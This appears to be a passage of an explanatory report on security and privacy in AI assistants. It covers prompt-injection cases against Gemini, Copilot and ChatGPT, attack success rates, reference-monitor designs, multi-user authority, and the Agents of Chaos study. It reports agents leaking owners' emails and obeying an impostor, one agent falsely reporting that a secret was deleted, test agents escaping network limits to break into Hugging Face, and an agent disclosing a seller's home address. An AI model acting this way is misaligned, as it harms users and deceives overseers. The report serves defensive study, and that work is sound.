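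According to Miggo, many companies' calendar settings allowed the attacker to see the new event and read the summary. The calendar's privacy rules still protected the original meetings, but Gemini had copied their contents into an event that those rules allowed the attacker to see.

Chu observes that assistants can cause harm through a combination of authorised actions, even when no single action is at fault. This nearly describes the case here, but "permitted" is more accurate than "authorised", because nobody entitled to instruct Gemini had asked for the new event. Gemini first went from reading to creating an unwanted event, which the sharing settings then turned into a leak. Google could have stopped this by preventing questions about availability from creating events, as could an employer by keeping new events private by default.

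A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would probably have missed the calendar invitation. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* quotes Miggo as explaining that the text could plausibly have been a user's request and did harm only when Gemini carried it out with its tools' permissions. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

### EchoLeak and a different way out

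EchoLeak also began with an outsider's message and an employee's ordinary question. Aim Security reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and the public learned of the flaw in June.

When the employee asked Copilot about her work, it retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, Copilot selected sensitive information and put it in a reference to outside content. The software that displayed the answer fetched that content automatically, and the request sent the information to the attacker. People call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, although she did have to use Copilot.

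Microsoft had placed three safeguards along this route. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but it missed the email, which looked like a message to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it failed to recognise the form of this link. A rule limited which sites the display software could contact, but a Microsoft service on the approved list relayed the request.

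The data left by different routes in the two cases. Gemini put it in a new event, which the employer's sharing settings let the attacker see. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so withholding that permission wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak. The data left through Microsoft's own display software and one of its services, which customers didn't control. Ravia, who led the research, writes that to the team's knowledge no administrator's setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Microsoft's newer option to keep external emails out of Copilot's answers should now block the attacker's email, but it also makes Copilot less useful for work with clients.

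A related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, called ShadowLeak, took data out by a route that was even harder for a customer to see. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers. A firm that monitored only its own computers might have seen no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

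Accounts differ on how serious and how new EchoLeak was. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production system. But Willison had already listed similar demonstrations against ChatGPT, Slack and other products, going back to April 2023. He called EchoLeak an extended variant of those attacks (Willison, 2025). Ravia, whose employer sells protection against attacks of this kind, claims only that it was the first such attack on a major AI application to need no specific action by the user. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, so the case shows that the route existed, but not how often criminals use such routes.

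### Published test results and their conditions

AI developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. VentureBeat reported the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Claude Opus 5, from July, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August update to OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

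| Model | Test conditions | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% |
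| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks, written by another OpenAI model | Rate per attempt | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks, hidden in material from tools | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |

The results for Opus 4.6 range from zero to 78.6 per cent, so no single figure describes how well that model resists prompt injection. A firm would need the figure for the kind of assistant it uses.

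OpenAI's two figures measure different threats. In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions that rank above her own. In an indirect attack, an outsider works through an email, web page or file, which is the threat at the accountancy firm. The success rate was about 75 times higher for indirect attacks.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports that prompt-injection resistance improved more than any other part of its safety tests for agents, with gains in coding, computer use and browsing. But zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, the result would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. They aren't a random sample, since real attackers look for whatever the testers left out. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),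 OpenAI similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

Safeguards around a model can matter more than the choice of model. In browser tests that Anthropic published for the older Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0 per cent of attack attempts succeeded against the model alone, 7.6 per cent with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the chance that at least one would succeed could be much higher than these rates.

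### Repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The salesman can send 100 emails at almost no cost, and if each has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent.

Real attempts usually aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on a single attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. The gap is probably because some targets are much easier than others, so repeated attempts soon succeed against the easy ones but achieve little against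 the hard ones.

The 39 per cent is therefore close to the best an attacker can expect from repeating an attack against targets of mixed difficulty. If the attack always worked on one target in 200 and never on the rest, the average would still be 0.5 per cent, but repeating the attack on the same target wouldn't help. The attacker could still try more targets, and with one message to each of 10,000 assistants he can expect about 50 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent.

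An adaptive attacker changes each attempt based on earlier failures, so the success rate can rise. In that case the formula above, which assumes a fixed rate, would understate the danger. Testing with a fixed set of attacks can also understate it, because a developer can train a model to resist those attacks without making it resist new ones. Adding a second model to screen the first one's inputs or outputs doesn't remove the problem. The position paper cites research in which attackers developed a separate attack for each model and combined them to get past both.

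A tester has an easier job than a criminal in that the tester sees every response, while a stranger who emails the firm may never learn why an attempt failed. But the stranger could buy the same product and practise on his own account. For a real attack to succeed, the assistant also has to retrieve his message and the data has to reach him. TechRepublic similarly notes that OpenAI's rates describe attempts in its test environments and don't give the probability of a breach in a deployed product.

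### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that engineers stop relying on the model to refuse malicious instructions. Designers should treat the model the way an operating system treats the programs it runs, as software that may misbehave. Separate software, called a reference monitor, checks each action the model proposes against a policy before anything happens. Under this approach, if an email causes the model to request another client's payroll, there is no security violation as long as the monitor blocks the request.

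The monitor, the policy and the other parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure form the trusted computing base. The paper draws on five established principles:

- Least privilege means that a component gets only the access its task needs.
- Tamper resistance means that attackers can't alter the trusted computing base.
- Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every request, with no way round it.
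- Secure information flow means that sensitive information doesn't reach untrusted places, even indirectly.
- The "human weak link" principle means that designers plan for people's mistakes, such as approving a request they don't understand or setting a policy that is too permissive.

In the Gemini case, least privilege would have let the assistant read the calendar to answer the user's question but not write to it. If she had asked for a new event, secure information flow would still have kept details of private meetings out of an event that outsiders could read.

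### Eleven attacks explained afterwards

The researchers apply the principles to eleven attacks on real products, several of which involve coding agents, assistants that write and run software. The Copilot attack among them dates from 2024 and, unlike EchoLeak, required the user to click a link. The table below lists the principles marked in the paper's summary table, and the last column shows where the paper's written explanations differ.

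| Case | What the outside text achieved | Principles marked | Difference in the written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Private data left through a link the user clicked | Least privilege, mediation, information flow | None |
| Devin, exposed ports | A coding agent opened its files to the internet | Least privilege, information flow | None |
| ChatGPT memory | Planted memories sent later conversations to an attacker | Tamper resistance, information flow | Adds least privilege |
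| Amp | A coding agent changed its own security settings | Tamper resistance, information flow | None |
| DeepSeek | An attacker took over a user's account | Mediation, information flow | None |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output controlled the user's command window | Mediation, information flow | None |
| ChatGPT Operator | A browsing agent copied personal details to an attacker's page | Information flow, human weak link | Omits human weak link |
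| Devin, secrets | A coding agent sent out stored credentials | Least privilege, information flow | None |
| Cursor | A support ticket led a code editor to leak credentials | Least privilege, information flow | Adds mediation and tamper resistance |
| Claude Code | Credentials left through a command that needed no approval | Least privilege, information flow | None |
| AI ClickFix | A web page led an agent to run a harmful command | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link | None |

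The written explanation of the ChatGPT memory case gives good reason to mark it under least privilege, which the table does not do. The app could contact any server at any time, whether or not the user's request called for it, so it had more access than it needed. With that correction, least privilege applies to seven of the eleven cases instead of six.

These discrepancies show that the classification involves judgement, but they don't undermine the paper's general argument. Secure information flow appears in every row, partly because the researchers interpret it to cover flows in both directions, which makes it fit nearly any prompt injection. They define it mainly as keeping sensitive data from leaking out, but in the first Devin case they apply it because the agent accepted instructions from an unknown source.

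The researchers also chose and explained the cases after the attacks were known. Ten of the eleven come from Embrace the Red, the blog of security researcher Johann Rehberger, which is also listed among the paper's affiliations. The collection includes no attack that the principles would have failed to prevent. It is good evidence that old security ideas can describe these failures, but it can't show how many new attacks an assistant built on them would stop. Testing that would require setting the policy first and then letting attackers try to defeat it.

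### Two objections

The researchers support using controls outside the model alongside robust models and model-based filters. They argue that neither a robust model nor a filter should be the only basis for authorising an action, because natural language is ambiguous and small changes to a model's input can change its behaviour. They also claim that persistent attackers will always defeat attempts to make a model separate instructions from data, but this is only a conjecture. One objection is that robust models and filters are enough, since outside controls take engineering work, slow the assistant down and block some useful tasks, while better models have already reduced successful attacks. Results like those for Opus 5 make this objection more plausible than it was a year earlier, but they don't give a company the kind of guarantee that an access rule can.

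Another objection is that capable models will break out of whatever contains them. The paper discusses a 2026 incident in OpenAI's internal testing, where agents with some safeguards switched off got past network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outsider had directed them. They got out through a shared service for downloading software, which could make internet requests on their behalf. The researchers reply that the containment didn't follow their principles, because the service had more access than it needed and the restrictions didn't cover the requests it made.

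This explains the incident well, but a defender could say the same after any escape. The explanation would be more convincing if someone had used the principles to identify the shared service as a weakness beforehand. The researchers concede that such containment is hard to build, especially when it depends on large, general-purpose services. They also point out that explicit rules provide an assurance that retraining a model does not. If the firm narrows what its assistant may do, and the rules still work as before, everything it had already prohibited stays prohibited.

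### Writing a policy for open-ended work

All of this depends on the monitor having a policy to enforce, and the paper treats writing one as an unsolved problem. A phone app usually has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list in advance the permissions it needs. But an assistant's purpose changes with each request, and sometimes partway through one.

A policy for requesting the bakery's missing records seems manageable, because it only has to let the assistant read the bakery's files and write to its owner. If the employee instead says "sort out the bakery's year-end", the assistant might need payroll records or a form from the tax office, and the form might come with directions the assistant has to follow. Nobody can list all of this beforehand, and a policy broad enough to cover every possibility would also permit some attacks.

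A language model could write a policy for each request, but the system's security would then depend on another model's judgement. The researchers would like to translate ordinary language into formal rules and verify the translation. The rules would have to allow the same actions as the original wording in every situation the assistant could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the meaning of words such as "sensitive" depends on context. The bakery's wage list, for example, is sensitive when it goes to a shift manager but not when it goes to the owner.

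Information-flow control, which labels data by source and restricts where it may go, also has difficulty when a model reads several sources. Nobody can yet tell which of them influenced a particular sentence, so the system has to attach all their labels to the output. If the assistant reads the spreadsheet containing both the bakery's list and the restaurant's payroll, even a harmless request for missing receipts carries the restaurant's label, and a strict rule would stop the assistant from sending it to the bakery. Someone could authorise an exception, but security researchers were struggling with how to do that safely long before assistants existed.

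## When several people give one assistant instructions

Authorising an exception only works if the assistant can tell who is authorising it. So far, the accountancy firm's assistant has worked for one employee at a time, and everyone else who wrote to it was an outsider. Suppose the firm now gives it its own email address and adds it to a group chat with partners, junior staff and a few clients. Most of these people are entitled to make some requests, but very few can ask for whatever they want.

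### Name, identity and authority

A displayed identity is the name that appears on a message. A verified identity is the account or person that a check has tied to the message, for example through a login or a user number that the sender can't change. Neither establishes the person's authority, which is what they are entitled to ask for. The table shows four requests to the firm's assistant for the restaurant's payroll.

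| Displayed identity | What a check finds | Authority over the payroll |
|---|---|---|
| A partner | A stranger's account | None |
| The bakery's owner | The bakery's owner | None, though she may see her own records |
| A partner, writing from a new private address | Nothing yet | Full, but the assistant can't tell |
| The employee who runs the restaurant's payroll | That employee | She may read it but not send it to other clients |

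An assistant that relied on displayed names would give the stranger the payroll. One that verified identities but had no record of each person's authority might give it to the bakery's owner, because she is who she claims to be. A record of authority is useful only if the assistant can match it to the person writing. The assistant still needs displayed names to follow a conversation in which someone writes "do what Maria asked".

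A person's authority also depends on the subject. A managing partner can overrule a junior employee about which client to pursue first, but that doesn't entitle him to read her medical notes. *Harness-MU* (2026), a proposed design for assistants with several users, therefore gives each user a level of authority and each sensitive item a set of authorised people, and nothing said in the conversation can change either. This protects against users persuading the assistant to give them more authority or access, but a partner who goes on leave would have to delegate her authority outside the conversation.

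The model may have no separate place for any of this information. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that training data normally assign every instruction to a single "user" role. The interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different users, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages into that one role, with names attached.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

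*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) studied what can go wrong in such an arrangement. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents that ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, stored memory and tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a shell for running commands on it, an email account, and access to the group-chat service Discord. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

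The paper calls the person who set up an agent and controlled its permissions its owner, who is therefore both operator and user. Anyone else who interacts with the agent is a non-owner. The agents' standing instructions named their owners, but the model could not verify who was writing. The paper presents eleven case studies and five more in which the attack failed or the outcome differed from what the researchers had expected.

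### The email records

One researcher, who was not Ash's owner, had complained to Ash that it wasn't receiving his emails. In a new private channel, he asked for a list of them, and Ash reasonably gave him the four he had sent. He then said that his colleagues' emails mattered too and that he was short of time. Ash sent him a file of 124 records with the senders and subjects of emails in its mailbox, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash gave him the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

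The mailbox belonged to the agent, so people who wrote to it knew that an assistant would read their messages. But nobody had decided what one correspondent could learn about another's messages. Verifying the researcher's account wouldn't have settled what the researcher was entitled to read.

Testing the model with a single question would probably have missed this failure, since Ash's first answer was properly limited. To reproduce it, a tester would need a mailbox with several people's messages, a named owner, a requester who isn't the owner, and a conversation long enough for the requester to ask for more.

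### The Social Security number

The researchers gave Jarvis a fictional owner, Daniel Varga, and planted emails in his mailbox that contained his Social Security number, bank account number and health details. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked directly for the Social Security number. When the non-owner asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis disclosed everything, including the number.

The refusal seems to have depended on the type of data requested, when it should have depended on who was asking. The number was in an exchange about a shoe refund, which a stranger had no right to read even with the number removed. The non-owner had mentioned Daniel by name and claimed his team was working with the agent. Nobody had specified whether that gave someone access to the owner's mail.

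This would be the easiest of the four cases to find with a model-level test. A tester could give the model the email, say whose it is, and have a stranger ask for it. But the model would pass if the stranger asked only for the number.

### The secret and the mail reset

Another researcher asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and Ash agreed. It then announced on a public Discord channel that it would reply silently by email, which revealed that there was a secret. The researcher asked Ash to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it suggested resetting the whole account. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm.

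The reset removed Ash's local mail set-up, so Ash could no longer use its email. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The paper later describes Ash as having deleted the owner's entire mail server, which overstates the damage, since the mailbox survived and the owner could reinstall the software by hand.

Ash was right to ask for confirmation before a drastic step, but it asked the person who wanted the step taken. Nobody had specified who had to approve a destructive action, or whether a promise to a stranger could outweigh the owner's need for working email.

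A model-level test could present that conflict and record what the model proposes, but it couldn't show that the report was false, because the evidence was on the mail provider's servers. To detect that, a tester would have to connect the agent to a real account and check the mailbox afterwards.

### The owner's name in a new channel

In the identity-spoofing case, a non-owner took the display name of Ash's owner, Chris. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account still had the non-owner's user ID and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, where it had no record of its earlier suspicion, Ash accepted the name. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files holding its memory, tool settings and character. The impostor could also rename it and reassign administrative access.

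Discord supplied a reliable account ID, but nothing tied Chris's role as owner to that ID in every channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the ID to the agent's standing instructions, but warn that this becomes harder when an agent works across several platforms. They also link the attack to models' fundamental inability to separate instructions from data, which seems too pessimistic for this case. A reference monitor outside the model could compare the sender's ID with the owner's before allowing any deletion, regardless of what the model had concluded from the name. This check wouldn't help if someone had taken over Chris's account.

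Testing the model alone couldn't show whether the agent is safe from impostors, because that depends on which identity information the scaffold supplies and what carries over between channels. Even tests of the whole system could mislead, since several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. After the two weeks, a researcher used the same kind of impersonation to make Ash email a fabricated accusation to its contacts, so an impostor can also harm people who have never used the agent.

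### What the cases can establish

One successful attempt proves that a weakness exists, but Shapira and colleagues state that they weren't trying to estimate failure rates, and their records wouldn't allow it because they didn't document every unsuccessful attempt. The cases also can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers didn't put the same requests to every agent. All four cases above involve agents running Kimi K2.5, but Doug and Mira, which ran Claude, also carried out many file and shell commands for non-owners.

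The agents had far wider permissions than the accountancy firm's assistant would need. They could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and rewrite their own instructions. The software was also immature. Scheduled tasks often failed, people had to repair agents by hand, and the researchers upgraded OpenClaw partway through. Ash might never have suggested a reset if its mail program had been able to delete one message. But wide access isn't limited to the laboratory, since OpenClaw on a personal computer can by default reach all the files and credentials there.

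The agents also resisted several attacks. One refused to forge an email's sender, and another rejected more than 14 variations of a message with fake tags claiming special privileges. Jarvis, which had disclosed its owner's bank details, refused to alter the stored emails. Doug and Mira rejected an email whose sender claimed to be their owner and said an impostor controlled his accounts. But they checked the claim by asking the Discord account that the impostor supposedly controlled, and an impostor would have given them the same reassurance.

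Doug and Mira had the same owner and ran the same model, yet when a researcher asked each to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. One trial each is too few to tell whether the difference came from their earlier conversations or from chance variation in the model's output.

A control condition with restricted permissions would help separate the causes. Researchers could repeatedly give the same requests to two versions of each agent. One version would keep the original permissions. In the other, non-owners could retrieve only their own correspondence, and destructive commands would need approval from the owner's verified account. The researchers should also count how many legitimate requests each version completes, because an agent could avoid leaks by refusing every request.

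If the restricted Ash stopped sending out other people's emails, that would show the leak depended on its access. Its false reports might continue, since an agent can claim success no matter what tools it has. Removing shell access alone probably wouldn't have stopped Jarvis, because handling the owner's mail was part of its job. Only a rule about who may receive which emails would address that failure.

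### What other people's presence changes

Yang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of 26 models in invented workplaces. In one task, people of different rank make conflicting requests, such as when a chief executive halts a project that an engineer wants to continue. In another, the model controls access to confidential records while simulated users ask for them over several rounds. Some users are entitled to the records, and others try to persuade the model to release them anyway.

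The best models usually work out whose request takes priority. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each scored 96.9 out of 100 for choosing the right requests. Carrying out those requests was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 per cent when people's requests agreed to 86.8 per cent when they conflicted.

On confidential records, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for serving the people entitled to them. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 for privacy and 84.1 for serving those people. Its privacy score was 99.7 in the first round, so a one-round test would not have shown the decline over the next nine.

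Yang and colleagues reran the same conversations on four older models with only one person speaking, to see whether the presence of other people mattered.

| Model | Privacy: group | Privacy: one speaker | Serving authorised people: group | Serving authorised people: one speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3 | 89.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2 | 94.0 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
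| Qwen3-30B | 96.9 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 98.8 |

Every model served authorised people better when nobody else was speaking, but the effect on privacy varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected the records better against a lone attacker, while the other three models protected them better in a group. GPT-5.2 had no leaks in the group but many with a lone attacker. A test with a single user could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it would be in the firm's group chat, and the tester would have to run both versions to know which.

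Conflicting requests don't explain every error. When the models received only the top-ranking person's request, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B carried it out more accurately, but GPT-5.2's accuracy hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse.

Telling the model who everyone is did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues gave the same four models an authenticated list of identities, roles and authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the changes for the other two could have been due to chance. In a separate test, the rules gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on titles even when the rules contradicted them. The other three models were largely unaffected.

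These results favour enforcing authority in software outside the model. They come from invented scenarios, though, and the comparisons with a single speaker don't include the newest models.

### Shared accounts and households

When people share an account, verifying the account doesn't verify the person using it. If three employees at the firm log in as "payroll", the assistant can't tell which of them made a request. One of them may have moved to another team last month and no longer have a right to the records.

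A couple who share an assistant at home have the same problem, with higher personal stakes. If one of them has been writing to a divorce lawyer and the other asks for a summary of the week's emails, both partners are using the correct account. Voice recognition or separate logins might identify who is asking, but the assistant would still need to know what each partner may learn about the other.

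Households also have no organisation chart to settle whose instructions an assistant should follow. A parent may set rules for a young child's use of the assistant, but paying for it doesn't entitle the parent to read a lodger's messages. A guest may reasonably turn on the lights but not change who can unlock the front door. Yang and colleagues say they aren't recommending the fixed hierarchy used in their tests. They want authority to come from explicit policies on ownership, delegation and consent, and users to be able to contest an assistant's decisions. Few families write such policies down, and scores from tests set in invented workplaces don't measure how often assistants get these decisions wrong at home.

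### Messages from other agents

Suppose the bakery gets its own assistant, which tells the firm's assistant that the owner has agreed to send the wage list to her new bookkeeper. A digital signature could prove that the message came from the bakery's assistant, but not that the owner had agreed. The bakery's assistant might have misread her email, or the bookkeeper might have told it that the owner had agreed.

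Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They explain that a chain of exchanges can be unsafe even when each exchange is valid, because agents that summarise, translate or delegate a task can lose information that a later check needs about where the task came from, what it was for or who authorised it. The firm's assistant would therefore need evidence of the owner's approval that it could check itself.

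*Agents of Chaos* shows how a non-owner's influence over agents can extend beyond the original request. A non-owner told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. They also began designing a system to coordinate with each other, which nobody had requested. Ash also gave another agent, Jarvis, a link to a set of rules that a non-owner could edit, potentially extending that person's influence to a second agent.

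Messages between agents can also improve security. After Mira moved a file that Doug had refused to move, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was making suspicious requests to both agents. Mira replied that it would refuse such requests from her in future. But agreement between agents is weak evidence when they rely on the same source. When Doug and Mira rejected the supposed owner's email, both trusted the same Discord account, so the second opinion added little.

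A failure in a system with several agents may not require more than one. To test this, Yang, Xu and colleagues recommend removing the relation between agents, where possible, and checking whether the failure persists, weakens or disappears. Jarvis's disclosure needed only one agent and one stranger, so it would presumably persist. The nine-day exchange would disappear, because it consisted entirely of two agents answering each other.

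## How private information reaches the wrong people

Jarvis disclosed its owner's bank details because a stranger asked for the email that contained them. Private information can also reach the wrong people when nobody is trying to get it, because a user shares more than she realises or software copies something from one setting into another. The table shows four such routes at the accountancy firm.

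| Route | What enters | Who changes the audience | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing feature | A conversation about the bakery's wages | The employee, by sharing a link to it | The employee, if the screen shows who can open the link |
| Inherited access rights | A salary file in a folder open to all staff | The administrator, by letting the assistant search that folder | The administrator, by checking old permissions |
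| Memory | What a client said about his health | The software, by adding a saved note to a later conversation | The employee, if she reads the draft closely |
| Reuse by the developer | A photograph uploaded from an employee's personal account | The developer, by passing uploads to its research systems | Probably only the developer |

### Sharing a conversation

Some assistants let users share a conversation through a link, which may work for anyone who has it. An employee who sends such a link to one colleague probably expects only that colleague to read the conversation. But the colleague can forward the link, and a search engine that finds it on another web page may add the conversation to its results. Ars Technica's *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet* mentions earlier leaks in which ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google searches.

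The article is mainly about a different leak, in which text from ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which searches lead to their sites. Packer and Manić, who investigated the leak, proposed that Google had split an OpenAI web address into search words, and that the text then reached sites that ranked highly for those words, including some that had covered the earlier leaks. This explanation is unproven, and it remained unclear exactly what OpenAI had fixed. The website owners could see the text in their reports, but the people who had typed it probably had no sign that anything was wrong.

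A company can also change what others can do with material that is already public. On 7 July 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026), anyone who knew the username of a public Instagram account could generate images with that person's face. Meta turned this on by default and did not notify the person, then removed the feature three days later.

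The accounts were public from the start, so an analysis based only on who could see the photographs would find no change. The problem is visible under contextual integrity, which evaluates a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Someone who posts holiday pictures for anyone to look at hasn't agreed to let strangers make new pictures of her.

### Access rights inherited from old files

Suppose a partner at the firm once saved a spreadsheet of staff salaries in a folder that everyone could open, because a colleague needed to check it that afternoon, and never moved it. The folder had a dull name, and a junior employee would have had to open many others to come across it. The permissions were wrong from the first day, but the salaries stayed private in practice because they were hard to find.

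When an assistant searches files by their content, employees can get information from a file without having to find it themselves. If an employee asks what the firm usually pays a bookkeeper, the assistant may take the answer from a spreadsheet of her colleagues' salaries that she didn't know existed. She wasn't looking for their salaries, and the assistant opened only a file she was allowed to open.

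The administrator could find the partner's folder by listing every file that all staff can open, ideally before connecting the assistant. Testing the model could not reveal it. Someone would still have to judge which of the listed files are sensitive, and stricter permissions would lock some people out of files they need. Leaving the old folders out of the search is quicker, but it makes the assistant less useful for questions about past work. The employee might also notice the odd answer, but she may not want to report that she has seen what everyone earns.

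### Software fault or operator's error

Some firms add a second control because file permissions alone are too coarse. Staff label a document or email confidential, and the administrator sets a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that should keep Copilot from processing anything with that label. The salary spreadsheet should then stay out of Copilot's answers even though every employee can open it.

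If the information appears anyway, the firm has to work out whose mistake it was. The operator was at fault if nobody applied the label, or if the administrator never set the policy or set it for the wrong product. If the label and policy were both in place and Copilot failed to follow them, the software was at fault, and changing the firm's settings is unlikely to fix the problem properly.

By this test, the Copilot Chat failure described in the first section was a software fault. In a notice quoted in Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*, Microsoft acknowledged that the failure occurred even where both the label and the policy were in place. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes an advisory dated 3 February in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue". The pattern supports this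 explanation, since administrators at separate firms are unlikely to have all made a mistake that exposed only Sent Items and Drafts.

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, 13 days before the date on the advisory, and the fault may have existed for some time before that. An administrator who tested the policy only with a labelled email in the inbox would have seen it work.

Accounts differ on who saw the protected content. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) claims that Copilot summarized it for anyone who asked, which is an overstatement if Microsoft is right that nobody gained new access. The affected folders mostly hold messages the user wrote, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that they presumably include whole threads, with other people's messages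 in them.

More people could still have seen the information afterwards. If a summary in a chat window doesn't carry the original email's confidentiality label, an employee might paste it into a memo for the whole office without realising the email was confidential. None of these reports describes this happening.

### What memory carries into the next conversation

An assistant with memory saves text from earlier conversations, or a summary of it. When the user makes a later request, the assistant adds whatever saved material seems relevant. This moves data from one conversation to another, even when both are in the same account.

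Suppose the restaurant's owner tells the firm that his accounts are late because he has been in hospital. The employee asks the assistant to draft a letter to the tax office requesting more time, and the letter gives the reason. Two months later the restaurant's landlord asks why the accounts aren't ready. The employee asks the assistant to reply, and it finds a note about the delay and mentions the hospital. The employee was entitled to the information both times, so a check on her access would find nothing wrong. But the note didn't record that the owner had shared the information only so the firm could deal with the tax office.

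Memory can also produce information that nobody supplied. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* gives the example of a person who listens to a playlist called "depressing songs". The music service has only that information, but an assistant that can also read the person's messages might infer how they feel and why. Even a wrong inference about someone's mental health could do harm if it reached an employer.

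Assistants take in other people's information in the same way. Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, observes in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) that an agent reading a user's inbox also reads what friends and family sent, whether or not they agreed to it. These people usually have no way of knowing what the assistant has kept.

Turning off an assistant's memory may not delete what it has already stored. The Los Angeles Times reports that users of OpenAI's "dots", agents that run continuously, can stop them from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but that this doesn't automatically delete information the agent received earlier. Copies may also remain after a user deletes the original. Microsoft's Recall feature, announced in May 2024, saved a picture of the screen every few seconds so that the user could find things again. One security analysis,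 described by Privacy International, found that messages deleted from an email or chat program stayed in Recall's database.

A test for this kind of leak needs at least two conversations and a fact that is appropriate to mention in the first but not in the second. The tester has to let the assistant decide whether to bring it up.

### The address that Muse gave to a buyer

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new Muse agent manage his listings on Facebook Marketplace. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays the Guardian's account. When a buyer asked whether a keyboard was still available, Muse said yes, agreed on a price and sent him Robb's home address. Several hours later the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside. Muse answered "yep I'm here!", though Robb was not there,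 and the family left after 20 minutes. The buyer thought he had been writing to Robb, who didn't know about the sale.

Robb had entered the address as his pickup location. According to the Los Angeles Times, he later learned that the disclosure resulted from an "always allow" permission he had granted when he first connected Muse to Marketplace. He had assumed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out his address. The five parameters of contextual integrity show where the actual flow of information differed from the one he expected.

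| Parameter | What Robb expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
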